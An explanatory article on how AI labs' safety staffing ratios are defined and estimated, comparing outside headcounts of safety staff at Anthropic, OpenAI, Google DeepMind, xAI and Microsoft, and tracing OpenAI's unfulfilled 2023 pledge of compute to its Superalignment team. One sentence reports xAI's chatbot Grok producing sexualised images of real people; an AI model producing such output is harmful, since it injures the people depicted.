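# Safety staffing ratios at AI labs and the tracking of lab safety commitments

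## What counts as safety staff, and as a share of what

A safety staffing ratio is the share of an AI company's staff whose main job is to reduce harm from AI systems. Companies that build the most capable models routinely say that safety matters to them, and the ratio is one way to test that claim. In the opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of this kind and likened the investment in safety roles to "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems.

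Whether she is right depends on who is counted. The debate over these ratios is about how large they are, whether a promised minimum would mean anything, and who checks them. These questions are hard to answer while companies, journalists and researchers use the same words for different groups of people.

### Frontier labs and their safety jobs

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Few companies do this because it takes enormous amounts of computing power. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) focused on companies whose models take tens of millions of dollars' worth of computation to train, and studied Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists these three among the largest frontier developers, along with Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI,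 which many sources still call xAI.

Several kinds of job at these companies have some claim to be safety work:

- Alignment researchers look for ways to train a model so that it does what its developers intend, including on tasks where people can't easily check the result.
- Interpretability researchers study the inside of a trained model and try to translate its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, into concepts a person can understand.
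- Evaluators of dangerous capabilities test whether a model could, say, help someone make a biological weapon, so that the company can decide whether to release it or go on training it.
- Safeguards teams build the filters and monitors that stop people from misusing a model.
- Trust and safety staff write the rules for users, investigate abuse and close accounts.
- Security engineers protect the company's systems, and above all the model weights, from theft.
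- Policy staff deal with governments and often help to write the company's own safety rules.

Alignment researchers belong in almost any count of safety staff, though "alignment" is used in two senses. Delaney and colleagues use it to mean making AI systems act as the developer intends, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* explains it as whether AI behaviour is consistent with human values. A developer could intend something that most people would object to, but the distinction makes little difference to a headcount because much the same people work on both.

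Security engineers are harder to classify. They arguably count as safety staff because a thief who has a model's weights can strip away its safeguards, but any company with valuable secrets would employ them anyway. Anthropic's recent measures support both arguments. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters that make its weights harder to steal, and that it plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. Policy teams are mixed too, since one employee may draft the rules on when a model is too dangerous to release while a colleague lobbies against a safety bill.

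Published labels don't settle who counts as safety staff. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter's count of job listings, puts alignment and interpretability under "Research" and groups trust and safety with security engineering under "Safety/Security". Counting only the "Safety/Security" jobs would therefore leave out alignment and interpretability. Mathur reported on 1 December 2026 that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The headline calls all of this safety work. Because the four areas are counted together, the figures are little use for counting alignment staff alone.

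### Working out the ratio

The headcount ratio is the number of safety staff divided by a stated total, usually either research staff or all employees. Both halves of the fraction leave room for choice. Take an invented lab with 2,000 employees, 800 of them research staff. Of the 800, 60 do alignment (interpretability included), 40 run evaluations and 100 build safeguards. Outside the research staff, another 50 people do policy and 150 do security. The lab could truthfully report any of these figures:

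| Who counts as safety staff | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment only (60) | All employees (2,000) | 3% |
| Alignment only (60) | Research staff (800) | 7.5% |
| Alignment, evaluations, safeguards, policy, security (400) | All employees (2,000) | 20% |
| Alignment, evaluations, safeguards (200) | Research staff (800) | 25% |

The highest figure is more than eight times the lowest, without any misreporting or change in people's jobs. Some combinations of counts don't produce a valid share. Dividing all 400 by the 800 research staff would give 50%, but the 400 include policy and security people who aren't among the 800.

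The share also depends on how part-time safety work is counted. A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is one person's full working time, so two people who each spend half their time on safety make one FTE. If the invented lab's 100 safeguards staff spend half their hours on ordinary product engineering, they count as 50 FTE of safety work, and the lab's safety share falls from 25% to just under 19%. Counting only full-time safety teams understates safety work, because it misses everyone who works on safety now and then.

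A 2024 estimate of Microsoft's "responsible AI" staffing had most of these difficulties. Microsoft had announced that its responsible AI team had grown from 350 to 400 people, more than half of them full-time. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, guessed in *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) that this came to about 300 full-time equivalents. It compared that number with an outside estimate of Microsoft's AI workforce, 7,133 people in March 2023, and concluded that at most 4% of the workforce was working on responsible AI. "At most" is a bit strong, since it relies on the guess and on the workforce having grown since. But even if all 400 had worked full-time, the share would have been under 6%.

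The Center for AI Policy also objected to what the 400 people did. Microsoft's examples of the team's work included help for scientific discovery and an Excel add-in that helps users assess AI-generated code, which the group thought closer to market research than to safety research. It also pointed out that words such as "catastrophe" and "weapon" do not appear in Microsoft's 40-page report. The absence of those words is weak evidence of how hundreds of people spend their time. The examples are stronger evidence because Microsoft chose them.

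The total needs as much scrutiny as the count of safety staff. The number of all employees is the easiest total to find, and companies that sell shares have to publish it. Anthropic grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which takes the numbers from the company's stock-market filing. But much recent hiring has little to do with research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found in early March 2026 that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, compared with 31% and 28% for sales and related jobs. They warn that vacancies are not staff, since one listing may lead to ten hires or to none. Still, hiring leans clearly enough towards jobs outside research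 to matter for the ratio. If the invented lab hired 1,000 salespeople, its safety share would fall from 3% to 2% without any change in its research.

Narrower totals avoid that problem. Technical staff includes engineers and researchers but excludes departments such as sales and finance. A still narrower total counts only researchers working on frontier models. This comes closest to comparing the effort to make models safe with the effort to make them more capable, which is usually the comparison people want. It is also the hardest of these totals to establish from outside a lab, because a researcher's job title rarely indicates which model they work on.

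### People, money and compute

A lab can put money and compute into safety as well as staff, and the three may not rise and fall together. A small team with many chips may get more done than a large team waiting for them. Computing and infrastructure were also Anthropic's largest cost in the first half of 2026, at $8.95 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

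AI systems now do a growing part of the work, which makes headcount a weaker measure. In *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Rai describes how Anthropic reported that since April 2026 the value of its staff's use of Claude, its AI model, has exceeded its monthly personnel expenses. The comparison somewhat favors Claude because it values the usage at the prices customers pay and leaves stock-based pay out of personnel expenses. But the company also says that Claude increasingly automates evaluations and safety audits, which a count of employees would miss.

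The safety compute share is the part of a lab's computing power, or of its research computing power, that goes to safety work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes compute allocation among its three measurements. As with staffing ratios, the share depends on which total is used. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a made-up disclosure in which 64% of compute goes to research and development that advances capabilities and 4% to research and development that doesn't. That 4% of all compute is about 6% of research compute. Adding the 4% that runs safeguard classifiers, the programs that check for misuse, brings the share of all compute to 8%.

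A promise about any of these resources is an input commitment. One example is a minimum ratio, a promise or rule that the headcount ratio will not fall below a stated number. Frontier safety policies promise actions instead. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies set capability thresholds, such as a model's potential to help someone develop biological weapons, and commit the company to particular steps when a model reaches them. A promise of results would go further, for instance by guaranteeing that nobody will steal a given model's weights.

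Inputs are attractive to promise because they are easier to count than results, but more staff don't guarantee better results. A lab can also raise its ratio by relabelling existing work as safety work. The invented lab could go from 7.5% to 25% without hiring anyone by adding evaluations and safeguards to its definition.

A promise of this kind is worth little unless somebody checks it. Some outside groups publish scorecards that grade several companies against the same criteria. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. Embedded evaluators get a closer look because they are outside assessors who work inside a lab, with access close to that of its own risk staff. Anthropic plans to take in evaluators from several organisations. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland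 (2026) calls for companies to report regularly how they use compute and for third-party auditors to verify the reports.

### Work that serves both safety and capability

Even an auditor with full access would find some work hard to classify, because it makes a model both safer and more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its usual form, people compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. Engineers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate a new answer. They then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly more often.

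Researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique, and it makes chatbots less likely to insult their users. As Delaney and colleagues point out, it also makes them more likely to respond helpfully, which is what customers pay for. An engineer who runs RLHF on a commercial model could therefore reasonably be counted as either safety or capabilities staff. Delaney and colleagues accept that there is "no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research", and where it is drawn greatly affects their count. Of the 80 safety papers they found from the three companies, 31 were about enhancing human feedback, the largest category by a clear margin. Excluding all 31 would remove too much, though, since the category includes methods such as debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which were still too undeveloped to improve a product.

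Researchers have worried for years that safety work can also advance capabilities. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialists' feedback, expresses the hope that better RLHF will help with tasks that are hard to specify, including alignment research. It also acknowledges that better reward models may lead to further capability gains and so hasten the dangers of advanced AI.

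One way to sort such work is by whether it improves safety more than general capability, as *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes. Anomaly detection, the ability to notice unusual inputs, can meet this standard because researchers can improve it without making the model much more capable overall. *Safetywashing* (2024) measures whether scores on common safety benchmarks are highly correlated with general capability and training compute across chat models. Where they are, a lab can pass off ordinary progress as safety research, which the paper calls safetywashing. This kind of test is sensible for a benchmark but much harder to apply to a list of employees, because someone would have to judge the effects of each person's projects.

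Dean and Larsen propose a stricter rule for compute, under which anything that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. They admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases. The strict rule suits their aim of slowing capabilities research because it stops labs from classifying such research as safety work. The same rule would exclude a good deal of real safety work if it were used to count staff.

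The invented lab shows how much the rule matters. Suppose 20 of its 60 alignment researchers work on human feedback. The strict rule excludes them, which lowers alignment from 7.5% of research staff to 5%. Now suppose 100 other researchers tune the model's answers for customers, and the lab adds them to its broad count of 200 on the grounds that a well-behaved product is a safe one. This raises the broad ratio to 37.5%.

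Counts of papers have the same weakness. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) classed 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six universities as "safety & reliability" research. That is about 12%, but plenty of reliability research would interest a company with no concern about safety. *How much of AI labs research is safety*, a January 2026 attempt to measure the companies' effort by their publications, expresses doubt that the resulting number has much connection with that effort.

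The overlap also affects how much a lab gives up by making a promise. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Among the fixed shares tested, the lab loses little by committing to one before the safety technology is known, unless the safety work also advances capability. The model is simplified and covers compute rather than staff, but the exception describes RLHF rather well. Outsiders who count staff rely mostly on job titles and published papers, so they can seldom tell how much of a person's safety work also advances capability.

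## Counts of safety staff made from outside the labs

The labs declined to give Olson staffing figures for her Bloomberg column of 18 March 2026, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. It searched public sources and found 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of a combined workforce it put at more than 11,000. The column, which also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, doesn't give a percentage, but 373 out of 11,000 is about 3.4%.

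Other outsiders have based their counts on team pages, former employees' accounts, company announcements and publication lists. They counted different things, so one count can be several times as large as another for the same company.

### Profiles, websites and team pages

Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It looked for a broad range of safety work, including alignment, security and keeping chatbots from sending users into psychosis. To give the companies the benefit of the doubt, it also included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

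Some of these choices inflate the count. Bug bounty participants are mostly outsiders, and temporary fellows may not be among the 11,000 employees either. Olson doesn't say how many of the 373 belong to these groups. Relying on public profiles lowers the count, since Glass.ai would miss an engineer who builds safeguards but whose LinkedIn page mentions only machine learning. Olson accepts that the analysis probably missed some relevant staff.

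OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told her that the estimates were too low. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its safety staff "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety work is spread across all its key teams. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, Google DeepMind said its team was extensive, and xAI didn't reply. Anthropic's objection is reasonable, since a search for safety jobs will miss the most people at a company that spreads the work across teams. But none of the three companies offered a better number, so the size of the error is unknown.

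An undercount would have to be very large to change the overall picture. If Glass.ai found only half of the real safety staff, the share would still be under 7%. For the share to reach 10%, the four labs would need 1,100 safety staff, and Glass.ai would have missed about two out of every three.

The total is a bigger problem, because the 11,000 includes all employees, not only researchers. If 4,000 of them did research, the 373 people would equal about 9% of research staff, although some of the 373 do security or other work outside research. Nobody has published the number of researchers at the four labs, so the count can't show how research effort is divided between safety and other work.

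Figures for single companies are even less certain. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so its 119 safety staff made up between 2% and 13% of its workforce in March 2026, depending on how much of that growth had happened by then.

In her column, Olson draws some conclusions that a headcount can't support. She compares investment in safety roles with the money going into more powerful systems, but gives no spending figures for either. She also suggests that labs which won't disclose their safety staffing may not treat safety as the priority they claim it is. Their refusal is weak evidence of this because, as she points out, the labs are secretive about most things.

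She gives two examples of how few people may be responsible for a celebrated project. One person was the main author of Anthropic's 84-page "constitution", the guidelines for how its model Claude should behave. At DeepMind, which has a workforce of about 4,000, a core team of roughly a dozen did most of the work on protein folding. That work won a share of a Nobel Prize, so the second example also shows that a small team can achieve a great deal, though such success can't be relied on.

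Some figures that circulate alongside the column aren't in it. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short web summary, gives about 200 safety staff for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, and says the counting method is undisclosed. The column does describe its method, and gives no separate number for either company. The xAI figure matches earlier Washington Post reporting, which counted a single team. The summary gives no source for the 200, so that figure is best ignored.

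A much narrower count gives much lower numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) covered the whole field of AI safety, including universities and non-profits, and estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents were working on technical safety research. Of these, it counted 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. By this count, the four companies together employed about 15% of the world's technical safety researchers, and the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50, had more than any of them. A separate list for governance and policy work adds 10 people each at OpenAI and DeepMind and has no entry for Anthropic.

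The author made what he called "an intuitive guess" based on each organisation's team page, LinkedIn, and the contributors to its research. For the labs, he also used their published research agendas. He counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, which leaves out most safeguards, security and policy staff, as well as anyone who does safety research some of the time. When a reader was surprised by the low figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, he agreed that he could be underestimating both, since they had been growing rapidly. Another reader thought that DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people, a third more than the estimate.

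One commenter went further and argued that the whole dataset was probably missing many people. The 2025 version gave much higher figures for past years than the 2022 version had. For 2016, for example, it gave more than 100 technical safety researchers, up from fewer than 50. The commenter reasoned that if each new edition finds people the last one missed, the present total may be too low by 50% to 100%. This suspicion is sensible, but part of the increase comes from a change in method that would raise the figures for past years even if nobody new were found. The old version assumed that an organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its current size. The new one gives every organisation its current size from the day of its founding, so DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010.

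The same assumption undermines the analysis's estimate that technical safety staff had grown by 21% a year. A commenter compared this with his own rough figure of 30% to 40% a year for capabilities researchers. If both were right, the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher would be falling by 7% to 14% a year. But because the analysis fixed each organisation's size at its founding, it could record growth only when a new organisation appeared. A lab that went from 5 safety researchers to 40 would show no growth. The 21% figure therefore can't be used to judge whether the labs' own safety teams are growing as fast as their capabilities teams.

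For Anthropic, the two counts are 40 people in 2025 and 119 in March 2026. This doesn't show that its safety staff tripled, because Glass.ai included kinds of work that the earlier analysis left out. Some of the difference is probably real growth, since the company was hiring quickly, but neither source gives enough detail to work out how much.

### Accounts from people who worked at the labs

Former employees can describe teams that leave little trace online. For example, two sources told Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin that the AI safety team at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had two or three people for most of 2025. The reporters published the figure in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from early 2026. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people.

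This count covers one team, whose job was to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons. A few senior leaders handled other parts of the work, including product safety and the model's behaviour, and three of them announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. X, the social network in the same group, had its own safety teams, although they found it hard to work out whom to contact at xAI. A search as broad as Glass.ai's would probably have found more than three people.

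The figure may also be out of date. In January 2026 xAI faced a scandal because its chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people. The company then began recruiting for its safety team. One of the new jobs was to build models that detect abuse, spam and threats to children. Filling that job would not change a count of alignment researchers.

*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) reports that xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek "basically don't have safety teams". The notes are the personal impressions of a contractor who tried in spring 2026 to find the headcount of every AI safety organisation for MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers. They give no numbers, and the contractor worked almost entirely from public information, which would miss a team that doesn't publicise its work. Still, the Washington Post's sources and the contractor's search are independent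 of each other, and both suggest that xAI had very few people working on safety.

The best-known figure for OpenAI comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left the company in April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems that could do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 of them remained by August 2024. The article names eight researchers who had left, including co-founder John Schulman. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led a team on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, had already resigned in May.

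Kokotajlo's figures of 30 and 16 describe how many members of a particular group stayed at OpenAI, not how the team's size changed. If OpenAI had hired 14 new AGI safety researchers over the same months, his figures would be the same, but 30 people would still be doing the work. The company would still have lost a lot of experience.

The estimate also depends on one critic's memory and contacts. Kokotajlo had left four months earlier, though he still had friends doing this work at the company. He told Fortune that some of the remaining staff had moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects, so closing a team didn't necessarily end its members' research. He didn't count other OpenAI staff who worked on the safety of existing models. A spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record but gave no number of its own.

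Nobody has since repeated the same count. The 15 FTEs that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives for OpenAI don't confirm the 16. That figure was a guess from public pages about technical research, while the group Kokotajlo described worked on AGI safety more generally. The "dozens" that Siddiqui and colleagues mention for 2025 may cover different jobs from either. It therefore isn't possible to say whether OpenAI has rebuilt the group, let it shrink further or replaced it with people who do something else.

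### Microsoft's part-time members

Unlike the other companies here, Microsoft has published its own numbers. The Center for AI Policy combined them with an outside estimate of the company's AI workforce to reach its figure of at most 4% for responsible AI. Glass.ai also produced that workforce estimate, so it supplied the denominator for this figure and both the numerator and denominator for Bloomberg's.

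The numerator, 300 FTEs, depends on a guess about part-time work. It would be right if 200 of Microsoft's 400 people worked on responsible AI full-time and the other 200 spent half their hours on it. But nobody outside Microsoft knows how many hours the part-time people spend on it, and some may only attend one meeting a month.

An earlier announcement shows how much this matters. In May 2023, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023), the company said that nearly 350 people were working on responsible AI, only 129 of them full time. This was two months after the date of the workforce estimate, so the two numbers fit together better than the pair that the Center for AI Policy used. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) then described growth of 16.6% in the second half of 2023, from 350 members to over 400, which works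 out at 408. These figures allow quite different answers:

| Who counts | Safety staff | AI workforce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, full-time staff only | 129 | 7,133 | 1.8% |
| May 2023, the others at half time | About 240 | 7,133 | 3.4% |
| End of 2023, full-time staff only | Just over 200 | 7,133 | 2.8% |
| End of 2023, the others at half time | About 300 | 7,133 | 4.2% |
| The same, if the workforce had grown to 10,000 | About 300 | 10,000 | 3.0% |
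| End of 2023, every member | 408 | 7,133 | 5.7% |

The figure of 10,000 is invented, but some growth in the workforce is likely, and any growth lowers the share. The fourth row also shows that "at most 4%" is slightly wrong even on the Center for AI Policy's own assumptions.

Microsoft's report describes these people as a "community", a looser word than the "team" used in press coverage. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) notes that the additional members included existing employees as well as new hires. Some of the 16.6% growth therefore came from giving current staff new duties, which would be a real increase in safety work, or possibly from recognising duties they already had, which would be relabelling. The published numbers don't distinguish between the two.

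The number of full-time staff is more informative. It rose from 129 to more than 200, an increase of over 55%, while total membership grew by about a sixth. Microsoft had promised in 2023 to assign more people to responsible AI full time, and by its own figures it did. Those people may not work on the risks that most concern AI safety researchers, since "responsible AI" at Microsoft also covers fairness and privacy.

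### Publications as a substitute for staff

Lennart Finke tried to avoid the problem of job titles by counting the labs' publications. For *How much of AI labs research is safety* he collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's, going back to 2021, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from a publications index that begins in 2023. He asked Gemini, Google's language model, to estimate from each title how likely the publication was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He rounded the probability of safety so that each publication counted as either safety or not.

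To see how the safety share changed, Finke fitted a curve of connected straight segments for each company, assuming that the share moves gradually from one post to the next. OpenAI's share was rising and DeepMind's was rising slightly. Anthropic's showed what he calls a "very robust downwards trend", and he concluded that its reputation as the safety company was mostly a product of the period around 2023.

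Finke published his code and later the classifications, so the study is easy to repeat. But the samples are small. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so one post about a new product can shift a year's share considerably. The 90% confidence intervals for the companies overlap or nearly do. A title also gives the model very little information, especially for work such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes AI systems both safer and more useful. Rounding then removes any record of the model's uncertainty.

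A commenter found a more serious fault in the Anthropic result. The company publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program didn't search. If Anthropic wrote 20 posts a year, 12 of them on safety, and then moved 6 of the 12 to the other site, the measured share would drop from 60% to 43%, even though the company wrote as much about safety as before. Finke accepted the point and said he would probably need to make a second version. He had already suggested another harmless explanation, that the teams behind products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become more vocal. Until somebody includes the missing blog, the decline is weak evidence that Anthropic's safety effort has shrunk.

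The comparison between companies is also flawed because DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research that has little to do with its Gemini models. This lowers its safety share but is weak evidence of how it divides the work on those models. Finke warned that a paper in an index isn't equivalent to a post on a company's front page, and that OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for posting than Anthropic does. He suggested using preprints and weighting each one by its number of authors, which would better reflect how people spend their time.

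Neither change would account for the research that labs don't publish. As one commenter pointed out, labs rarely publish research that would help a competitor build a better model, while many still publish safety work. Finke replied that he would have expected at least the successful results to appear after about six months, but the commenter said that this seldom happens. The effect could be large. If a lab had 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects, and published half of the safety projects and one in twenty of the capability projects, outsiders would see 50 safety papers and 45 capability papers. They would conclude that more than half of the lab's research was about safety, when the true figure was 10%.

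Some labs publish almost nothing of either kind. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. It had raised $3 billion and had an estimated 50 employees, but its public output appeared to be a 217-word manifesto and a link for job applicants. An outside count of its safety staff could range from none, based on its publications, to all 50, based on its name.

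### The estimates side by side

The table leaves the share blank where a source gives no total to divide by.

| Estimate | Period | What was counted | Total | Share | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass.ai, for Olson | March 2026 | 373 safety staff at four labs, 119 of them at Anthropic | Over 11,000 employees | About 3.4% | Depends on public profiles and includes some non-employees |
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | 2025 | Technical safety FTEs: Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5 | | | Guesswork that the author thinks may be too low |
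| Two sources of Siddiqui and colleagues | Most of 2025 | Two or three people at xAI | | | Covers one team, before a recruiting drive |
| Kokotajlo, in Goldman | August 2024 | About 16 remaining of some 30 AGI safety staff at OpenAI | | | Leaves out new hires |
| Center for AI Policy | Staff at end of 2023, workforce in March 2023 | 300 responsible AI FTEs at Microsoft | 7,133 AI employees | About 4% | Guesses the hours of part-time members |
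| *How much of AI labs research is safety* | 2016 to 2025 | 378 publications from three labs | | Varies by year | Misses a safety blog and unpublished work |

Only two of the six estimates give a share of staff, and both are in the low single digits. They don't confirm each other, because they cover different companies and one is a share of all employees while the other is a share of AI employees. The Bloomberg count is the better evidence for frontier labs. It suggests that people an outsider can recognise as full-time safety staff were a small minority of the workforce in early 2026. Missed profiles could not plausibly make that minority large, unless the labs are right that much of their safety work happens in teams not labelled as safety teams.

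The evidence on xAI is also fairly good, at least for 2025. Its team had two or three people while its rivals had dozens, and differences in definition can hardly explain so large a gap. Ranking OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic is much harder. Anthropic comes first in the narrow count of researchers, with 40 to DeepMind's 30, but it has no lead if the reader who put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 is right.

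The estimates also don't show whether safety's share of staff is rising or falling. Showing that requires at least two counts of the same company by the same method, and only Microsoft comes close to having them. None of the estimates measures safety staff as a share of research staff, so outsiders still don't know the ratio that would best compare safety with capabilities work. The labs could calculate it quickly from their own records if they agreed on whom to count.

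## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI promised to put a fifth of the computing power it then had into research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. This is the best-known numerical promise of safety resources by a frontier lab. It concerned compute rather than staff, but it raises the same problems as a promised staffing ratio. Less than a year later, OpenAI had closed the team at the centre of the pledge, and half a dozen people familiar with its work said the team had never received the promised compute.

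### The wording

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, announced the pledge in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). It says OpenAI is starting a new team, led by the two of them, and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". A later passage repeats the 20% figure, adds the words "over the next four years" and says the compute is for work on "superintelligence alignment", where superintelligence means AI systems much smarter than humans.

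The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so chips it acquired in 2024 don't count towards the total. The post doesn't give that total or specify whether "secured" includes capacity that OpenAI had contracted for but couldn't use yet.

The phrase "over the next four years" sets a deadline of July 2027 but no schedule, so OpenAI could meet it by using the compute evenly or by leaving nearly all of it to the final year.

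It is also unclear who would receive the compute. "This effort" in the first version of the pledge could mean the new team or the problem it was meant to solve. After the second version, OpenAI calls the team its "chief basic research bet" but says it expects many teams to contribute.

Much of this detail was lost as the news spread. The South China Morning Post left out "to date", so the pledge could be read as covering compute that OpenAI had yet to acquire. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) kept the full wording but also quoted a tweet in which Leike shortened it: "20% of compute is not a small amount". Some readers concluded that OpenAI had promised a fifth of all the compute it would have until 2027.

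### A fixed amount and a growing total

A fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share of the total as the total grows. Suppose a lab can do 100 units of computing a year when it makes its pledge, and its capacity doubles every year. It would have 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth, or 1,500 altogether.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, Kahn (2024) reports that, according to one source, there were never any clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The source said nobody told the Superalignment team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. The table applies these possibilities to the invented lab, along with the popular belief that OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute. Percentages in brackets are shares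 of the lab's total compute in that year.

| What the lab owes | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything it has | 20 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 20% |
| A fifth of its original capacity, every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) | 5.3% |
| 5% of its original capacity, every year | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 5 (0.6%) | 1.3% |
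| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.3%) | 17 (2.1%) | 1.3% |

The most demanding version requires 300 units, 15 times as many as the least demanding, which requires 20. A lab that sets aside 20 units every year would still see the safety share of its compute fall from 20% to 2.5%. If its capacity tripled every year instead of doubling, the share would fall to about 0.7% by the fourth year.

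A lab that expects to grow quickly and has promised a fixed amount of compute without a schedule also has a good reason to delay. Using 20 units in the first year would take a fifth of the lab's compute, while using them in the fourth would take one-fortieth.

### Refused requests and the end of the team

Kahn's sources said that the Superalignment team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its compute through the regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects that came up between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down this team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and the sources said that others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, were involved in the decisions. McGrew,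 Murati and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

The team still did some research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a less powerful model to control a more powerful one. But one source said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back after a staff revolt. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another said the problems had been there from the start. The five sources' account suggests that the team's share of compute depended partly on one person's standing in the company, which a public pledge should have made unnecessary.

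All of these people spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company or both, but Leike said much the same under his own name. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues as another of Sam Altman’s chiefs follows Ilya*, reported on 15 May 2024 that Leike was leaving within hours of Sutskever. Two days later Leike posted that the day before had been his last, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He then wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

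In April 2026, Tech Brew relayed a more precise figure from The New Yorker, which reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of the compute, on the oldest hardware. Older chips generally do less work per hour, so a share measured in chips would overstate how much computing the team could do.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike in a joint post. They thanked him and said that the company had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They also described an approach that gave more weight to testing models under development than to theoretical work on making future ones safe. That approach is defensible as a research strategy, but it also suggests that OpenAI's priorities had changed, because the 2023 pledge was for research on future systems.

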